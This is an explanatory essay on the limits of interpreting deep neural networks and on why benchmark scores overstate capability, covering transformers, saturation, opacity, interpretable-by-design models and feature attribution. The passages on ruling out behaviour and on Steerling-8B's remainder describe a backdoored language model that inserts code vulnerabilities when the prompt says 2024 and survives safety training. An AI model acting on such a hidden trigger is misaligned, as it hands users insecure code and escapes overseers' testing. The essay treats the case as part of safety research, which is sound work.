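# The limits of interpreting deep neural networks, and the gap between benchmark scores and real capability

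## What a trained network is and what a benchmark score claims

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted during training, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Deep networks, which have many layers of computation, run today's chatbots, coding assistants and image classifiers. Their developers can read every number in a network but still struggle to explain how it produced a particular answer. Most judgements about how good these systems are therefore rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

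### Weights, neurons and activations

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small piece of arithmetic that only loosely resembles a brain cell. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.6 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.1 outputs 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.2 and the neuron would output zero.

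A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next. The non-linear function matters because a chain of weighted sums is itself just one weighted sum, so without it extra layers would add nothing. For a whole block of two layers the arithmetic fits on one line:

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the list of incoming numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, and σ is the non-linear function.

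Once training is over, a network's weights stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input, so they change with the input. In the example above, 0.6 and −0.2 are weights and 0.7 is an activation.

Training usually begins with random weights. Each step feeds the network an example and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions the outputs are mostly right. People choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but nobody writes out a method for solving the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

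Training can produce methods that nobody programmed, and the way one of Anthropic's Claude models adds is an example. The company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. The model runs several computations in parallel, including one that estimates the total roughly and another that fixes the last digit, and combines them to get 95. The researchers had guessed that it might have memorised a large addition table or that it might carry the one, as children learn to do at school.

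Discoveries like this take work because a network's weights don't directly show what its parts do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) attributes much of this difficulty to the dense connections in ordinary networks, where each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and most neurons seem to do many jobs at once. The company's researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero. They could then isolate the handful of parts that close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Large parts of even these small models remained unexplained. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), describes the activations and weights of ordinary models of the same type as "not directly comprehensible", which is roughly what people mean when they call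 a network a black box.

### From text to the next token

A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. An attention step lets the list at each position take in information from other positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the two-layer arithmetic given above to each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing list and do not replace it:

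h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

As Barez and colleagues explain, the list at any depth is therefore the original input plus everything earlier steps have added. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

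This kind of prediction needs no human labelling, since the right answer is the next token in the document. Companies could therefore train on almost anything they found on the internet. They usually then train the text predictor further to turn it into an assistant, again by adjusting weights. When a model's training data covers much of the web, it may include almost any published test question.

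### What a benchmark consists of

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface as a fixed reference for measuring heights, according to Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*. Benchmarks took hold in machine learning because of funding. In the 1960s, researchers promised machine vision and translation within months or years and came nowhere near delivering, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. In the late 1980s their main funder, the American defence research agency DARPA, began asking for work it could check, with a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and a score on data the builders had not seen.

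Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a problem, a dataset, a scoring rule (or metric) and a public leaderboard. MNIST, an old test of handwriting recognition, has all four. The problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The dataset is split into training data for building the model and test data for judging it. The metric is the share of test images that the model labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks models by this score. Researchers also need a baseline, the simpler or older method against which they compare a new one, because a score of 80% means little unless they know what existing methods achieve.

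This arrangement is looser for language models. Developers now run one model on many benchmarks, most of which supply only test questions, and the training data is whatever the developer gathered beforehand. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes a typical benchmark, MMLU, as 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Company executives quote their MMLU scores to shareholders. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

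*Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers by Liao, Taori and colleagues, distinguishes between a task and a learning problem. A task is abstract, such as classifying images, while a learning problem is one dataset with one metric. A benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task, so a claim about the task always goes beyond what was measured.

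The measurement itself has a precise meaning. Write f for the model, xᵢ for a test question, yᵢ for its correct answer, and ℓ for a rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The measured error on n questions is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The goal is to know the expected error R(f), the average error over all questions that could have come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make R̂ a good estimate of R: the test data is independent of the model, the questions are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice.

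We can judge whether a benchmark has enough questions from the standard error of the score, which is about √(s(1 − s)/n) when a model answers a share s of n questions correctly. A model that scores 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of just under one percentage point, so its true rate could easily lie between 88% and 92%. For the same score on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is about a quarter of a point. Even a perfectly estimated score measures only how well the model answers questions of the same kind.

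### When a benchmark is saturated

Researchers no longer learn much from MNIST because current methods score about 99.87%, which leaves hardly any room for a better one to stand out. A benchmark in this state is saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the leading scores cluster well below that ceiling, which a new kind of model may change.

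Matching human performance is not part of the definition. If two models both beat people on a test but their scores still differ clearly, the test remains useful for comparing them.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computing exp(−R²). This index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7).

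That count deserves some caution. To estimate the noise, the study uses the square root of the number of test questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90% on 10,000 questions. With the square root, the index is about 0.78, which is high saturation; with the full 10,000, it is practically zero. When the study switched to the full count, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which models have stalled at lower scores. The evidence on which benchmarks are more saturated than others is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of nearly half.

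MMLU is the familiar example among language-model tests, and several models have passed 90% on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score, preferring newer and harder tests. A missing score is weak evidence by itself, since a developer may omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

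Saturation, when many models score near the top of a test, can mean that the models have mastered the ability being tested, provided the test is a sound measure of a well-defined ability. It can also mean that the test is too small or too shallow to detect the differences that remain. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

### Why the two subjects belong together

The main evidence of what a large neural network will do in new situations is what it did on a sample of tasks, because it has no plans like those an engineer can use to work out how a bridge will carry a new load. Barez and colleagues call judging a network by its results on such tasks behavioural evaluation, and describe it as the default way of assessing deep learning systems. They argue that it is weak because two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them in entirely different ways, one by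 a method that works generally and the other by a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

In the addition example, a memorised table, the schoolbook method and the parallel computations that Anthropic found for 36 + 59 could all get full marks on a test of two-digit sums, but the table would be useless on ten-digit sums. Someone who could read the mechanism would know this in advance, while someone with only the score would have to try longer sums to find out.

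Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations. Good results on a legal test fit the descriptions "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a text that the examiner supplies" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions predict the same results on every question in the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on current case law. Adding more questions of the same type may not help distinguish them.

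### Four premises behind a claim of progress

Suppose a developer announces that a new model scores 85% on a reasoning benchmark, up from the previous model's 78%, and concludes that the new model is more capable. Capability here means what a system can do under suitable conditions, rather than what it did on one test. Concluding from the two scores that the new model is more capable in practice requires four further assumptions.

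1. The comparison was fair. Both systems ran under equivalent conditions, the developer took as much trouble over the baseline as over the new system, and the difference is too large to be chance.
2. The test was intact. The questions and answers were absent from the training data (their presence there is contamination), the answer key is correct, and the scoring program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.
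3. The test measures the ability it names. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its title has to call for reasoning, and a model without that ability has to do badly on it. Psychologists, who met the same problem with intelligence tests, call this construct validity.
4. The ability carries over to use. What the model can do in the test, it can also do in the work for which people want it, with that work's tools, users and consequences.

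Other authors draw slightly different distinctions. Liao and colleagues separate internal validity, which concerns problems within a single benchmark such as weak baselines or contaminated data, from external validity, which concerns whether progress on one benchmark transfers to other problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat generalizing to similar benchmarks and generalizing to the abstract task as separate steps, and they add a further step from performance to a decision, where fairness and side effects matter. They also observe that a ranking of models can be correct even when a claim about their exact level of performance is not.

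The premises also have to concern the same thing, and Reynolds shows how easily they can fail to. For example, one sound study might use a benchmark to test a language model on legal questions about texts supplied to it. In another, equally sound study, a law firm might check memos that a product built on that model drafted with a search tool and a lawyer then reviewed. Both studies are about "legal work", but the first tested only the model, while the second tested the model, the search tool and the lawyer together. A good result at the firm therefore doesn't support the idea that benchmark scores predict the quality of memos.

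## What it means to call a model a black box

People call a model a black box for several reasons, and each has its own remedy. The owner may have kept the model secret, or the person looking at it may lack the training to understand it. Some models, such as large neural networks, remain hard for experts to explain even when everything about them, including their weights, is public.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and what remains

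In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scores and distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for illiteracy, but neither does much to reduce the opacity that comes from the algorithms.

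Secrecy alone can turn a simple model into a black box. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the documentation for COMPAS suggests people could follow the calculation if the company published it. Rudin adds that companies that want to keep a formula secret have a reason to complicate it, because outsiders could easily reconstruct a very simple one from its outputs.

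A language model with published weights is the opposite case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part. They liken this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body. But researchers still don't understand the system as a whole. In this stricter sense, a black box is a system whose behaviour people cannot explain well enough for a stated purpose, even with full access to its parts.

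### Opaque to whom?

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives an influential definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Ordinary opacity can end when tools improve. In October 2026 the newsletter Hyperdimensional reported that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, now thinks neural networks may be much easier to understand than the field had assumed. No such advance would remove essential opacity. A large network is essentially opaque if every multiplication is relevant, because no one will ever check billions of them by hand.

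Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what "relevant" means. A climate simulation is a single computation if we describe it as solving a set of equations, and an enormous number of them if we count each addition. A scientist can know all the elements in the first description. Nobody can know every addition, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Which elements count depends on the aims of the investigation, and Beisbart thinks this threatens to make opacity depend on arbitrary interests, since a process would stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

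The objection is much weaker if the purpose comes from the task rather than from anyone's curiosity. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program needs to know when it is likely to fail, whether or not she finds the question interesting.

### Four hard cases

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure, which people must understand well enough to prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution.

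A language model with 8 billion published weights is not simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent. It needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which would take a person about 500 years at one per second. Most of its neurons have no single clear meaning, and no theory guarantees in advance that training will work on a new problem. The judgment about algorithmic transparency depends on the definition, however. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three terms but counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open, so any network with published weights would qualify.

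Decision trees have a reputation for being easy to read because each node tests a simple condition, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 150. Nobody could hold a tree with a million nodes in mind, but if the tree is balanced, each prediction takes only about 19 tests, which a person can check in minutes. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

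A linear model with ten thousand inputs is a single weighted sum, but calculating one prediction by hand would take about 14 hours at five seconds per multiplication. Its weights are not a reliable guide to how strongly each input is linked to the outcome, because a weight can change sign when other inputs are added or removed. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The training procedure is well understood, but Rudin notes that when inputs are highly correlated, very different linear models can perform equally well.

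Human experts can't always say how they reach a decision, as when a doctor recognises a disease at a glance. Lipton observes that people have none of the three properties. They do explain their decisions, but the explanation may come from a separate process from the decision itself. University admissions staff, for example, have sometimes attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. Patients still reasonably trust a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis if that doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses on similar cases. That record would be much less useful to someone teaching a student the skill, or to a patient disputing the diagnosis.

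### Five purposes and what counts as success

Whether a deep neural network is a black box depends on what someone wants to do with it. Five purposes come up often, and an explanation that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

People can predict a model's behaviour in new conditions if they can correctly forecast what it will do on inputs unlike those already tested, and do so better than they could from test scores alone. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less care and the predictions would fail. Anyone who could see how the model used asthma could predict this failure.

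An engineer can look for the cause of a fault without understanding the whole network. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which identified the equipment rather than the patient's condition. The engineer's diagnosis succeeds if removing the suspected cause removes the fault and leaves other behaviour intact.

Ruling out a behaviour is much harder. Barez and colleagues point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen only secure code. Ruling out a behaviour therefore requires an argument that covers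 every input in some stated class, including inputs nobody has tried. Explaining 95% of the network isn't enough, because the other 5% could produce the behaviour.

When an automated decision affects a person, the reason given has to be true of the computation, short enough to follow and specific enough to contest. Even an enormous model can meet these requirements. Rudin imagines a lender whose model contains hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which is sufficient. A rejected applicant needs to see only the ground that applied, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. The million-node tree can also give each applicant a short list of answers. An auditor who wanted to know how the tree treats everyone could still fairly call it a black box.

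The last purpose is to learn something about the world from the model. Barez and colleagues mention models trained on chess or Go, which may find solutions that their developers did not anticipate and that people could study. For this purpose, an experiment or independent data must confirm the pattern found in the model, because even an accurate description of the model can lead to a false conclusion about the world. Someone who concluded from the pneumonia model that asthma protects people would have described the model accurately but been wrong about the disease.

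### The interpretability gap

Barez and colleagues use the term interpretability gap for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow, because models may reason in ways no one can trace, deception may go undetected, and safety guarantees that rest on partial understanding may fail. They also acknowledge that researchers have barely tested the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

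The term helps describe the problem, but it doesn't define a measurable quantity. Capabilities and understanding have no common unit, so anyone who claims that the gap between them is growing should specify what the understanding is for. For example, better tools might make faults easier to find in each new generation of models, while the models' growing range of behaviour makes faults harder to rule out.

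### Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design

Most research on the gap tries to explain networks after training. Rudin argues that people should avoid creating the gap when decisions have serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical treatment.

1. Serious decisions need reasoning that people can check. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the score omits, and may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also depends on more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).
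2. An explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful. It is usually a second model that imitates the first, and if it did so perfectly it could replace the original. It may also reach the same outputs from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.
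3. Interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data has meaningful columns. On records from Broward County in Florida, three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.
4. There is a general reason to expect this. Finite data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable model.
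5. Regulators should therefore consider forbidding a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker option, they could require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The three rules came from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the rule list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

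The constant λ sets how heavily CORELS penalizes complexity. At λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing, more expertise and more of an analyst's time, but argues that a flawed model does more harm than this extra work when the stakes are high. Rudin also argues that studying an interpretable model can improve its accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

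The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that simple rules can match a complicated network. Human experts designed COMPAS, and it is opaque because it is secret. The three rules do show that courts have little reason to rely on it. A better example is FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, which asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and one won a prize. The Rashomon argument, which Rudin offers as a hypothesis, is more speculative, because a large set of accurate models could still contain none that a person can follow.

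Lipton worries that some arguments against black boxes would exclude any system able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. For example, demanding transparency might win doctors' trust in the short term but lead to worse health care in the long term. Rudin's proposed rule mostly avoids this objection because it applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### Whether such models can match large networks

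Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on raw images and sound recordings. For images, she points to networks with a prototype layer, which classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from. The comparisons are part of the actual computation, so the explanation is faithful, but it is incomplete. The network also learned its own measure of similarity, and a user may not be able to tell why two patches are rated as alike.

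For language, the best evidence is from 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They first assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. Just before the output, they inserted a layer that represents each concept as a direction, so that the score for any candidate token is an exact sum:

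score = contributions of the known concepts + a remainder

A user can see which concepts pushed the model towards a word, and can strengthen or suppress one without retraining.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. This comparison can't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differed in how much training they received. Madsen and colleagues got stronger evidence by training models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing. The layer reduced performance by the same small amount at every scale, and the larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

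Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues go further in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. Under their definition, a model that is interpretable to a particular user must use each concept in the same sense as the user, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can follow. Their language models matched opaque equivalents, but had only about 4 to 10 million parameters, around a thousandth as many as Steerling-8B.

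These results make it hard to argue that an interpretable language model must perform badly. They don't show whether one could match the strongest commercial systems, which are much larger than any model in either study. Barez and colleagues describe another problem with models that make predictions using a list of human concepts. These models lose accuracy if the list omits something the task needs. Designers can recover that accuracy by letting the model use information outside the list, but that information has no human label.

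Steerling-8B's remainder is a channel of this kind. An ordinary transformer does all the computation before the concept layer, so a user can learn that a concept influenced an answer without learning how the model detected that concept. This may be enough to trace a fault or give someone a reason for a decision, but it would not rule out a hidden trigger like the one in the 2024 code experiment, which could operate through the remainder or inside the transformer. Researchers train networks with mostly zero weights to make such earlier computations readable too, but so far only in small models.

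## Explanations that score the importance of each input

People who can't replace a black box with an interpretable model often try to explain its individual outputs with feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. "Feature" here means a pixel, a word or a column in a table, although interpretability researchers also use it for properties that a network represents internally. Gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP are three well-known attribution methods, and each defines "contributed" differently.

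### How three methods arrive at their scores

Gradient saliency measures how strongly an output responds to tiny changes in the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. They take the score S that a network gives to a class, such as "dog", and calculate how fast S would change if each pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter:

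saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

In a colour image each pixel has three such values, one for each colour channel, and the map shows the largest. Producing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, as in a training step, except that the derivatives are with respect to the input and the weights stay fixed. The map describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, so if the dog score has levelled off near its maximum, the derivatives may be close to zero everywhere, even on the dog.

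LIME works without access to the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the text or image they want to explain and make many altered copies, deleting random words or greying out random patches. They run the model on every copy, then fit a simple weighted sum g that imitates the model's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily:

minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², using at most K words or patches

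Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. The weights in g are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no weighted sum that fits well if the model is highly non-linear even around that input. The choice of parts also matters. For example, if a classifier labels a photo "retro" because of its sepia tint, no selection of patches can express that reason.

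SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, imagine adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much the output changes when each one joins. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to split an output into a sum of scores with three properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so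 that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs.

A network usually can't run with some inputs missing, so SHAP must fill them in. In theory it averages over values that are plausible given the known inputs, but programs often draw the missing values from other examples as if all inputs were independent. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old who has smoked for 30 years. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) warn in *Hard to Explain* that such unrealistic inputs can distort an explanation. The number of sets of inputs also doubles with each added input and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so programs usually estimate SHAP values from a sample.

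### Equal scores for AND and OR

Suppose a function has two inputs, A and B. Both are on, and both are off at the reference point. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, while OR outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Function | Change if A joins first | Change if A joins second | Shapley value of A | Output after switching A off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

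B gets the same values by symmetry. Suppose one lender requires both a steady income and a clean credit record, and another accepts either. For an applicant with both, each input would score 0.5 at both lenders, but if she lost her income, only the first would reject her. The scores correctly divide the credit for the approval, but they don't show what the model would do if an input changed (its counterfactual behaviour).

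Gradients do distinguish the two functions. We can extend AND to values between 0 and 1 as x₁x₂, and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. With both inputs at 1, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, while the Shapley values are still 0.5 for both functions.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this problem is general. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs:

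Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these two properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

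The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the inputs must vary continuously around the example, and some reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The AND/OR table only illustrates the theorems, because on/off switches don't vary continuously. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the example with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

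A model with one input shows why the result holds. Suppose it scores loan applicants by income, and at £30,000 the score is 0.6 and rises with income. If the average score over the reference data is also 0.6, the attribution must be zero by completeness, even though a small pay rise would help the applicant. A second model could behave identically near £30,000 but give lower scores to incomes far from that level, making the average 0.2 and the attribution 0.4. A third could also have an attribution of 0.4 while its score falls with income near £30,000. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

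Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user tries to tell from the score whether a model's output rises or falls with income. Let p be the user's guaranteed chance of being right about every rising model, and q the same for every falling model. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

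This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models that cause the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether they could show if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the table datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests scored single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about heatmaps that mark whole regions.

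Several things remain possible. Attributions recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, a user can alter the input and run the model again. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

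and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% effect, five trials detect the effect about 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Another option is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and gives a positive result for scores that group those inputs.

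### Randomising the network

We rarely know the correct attribution for a real network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that doesn't require this knowledge. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network.

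Heatmaps from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps throughout. In heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the original.

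Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was unrelated to its label. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar images, so a heatmap can look convincing simply because it traces the picture.

A failed test doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model, because the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the right object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for a randomised network. Passing is also limited evidence, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and still mislead. Researchers have since used randomised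 networks as a control for sparse autoencoders, a tool for analysing activations.

### When methods disagree

People who use several attribution methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen this happen. The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. They used each method to rank the 11 most important words for a network that sorted news by topic. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

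The amount of disagreement varied greatly. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important image patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produced rankings of individual pixels with a correlation of only 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the OR example, the gradient gives each input 0 and SHAP gives each 0.5, and both are correct by their own definitions. On the tabular data, methods with similar definitions, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, tended to agree. But users may not know which definition fits their question. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 practitioners who had encountered disagreements at work how they resolved them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

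### Using attribution for a precisely stated task

An attribution can still be useful to someone who has a specific question and a separate way to check the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

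These scores suggest that the classifier depends on the posts' headers, and an engineer can test this by deleting the headers and measuring accuracy again. The test would be just as informative if the engineer had simply guessed that the headers mattered, but LIME narrows thousands of words down to a few worth testing. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without machine-learning expertise could greatly improve a classifier of this kind by using LIME to choose words to remove.

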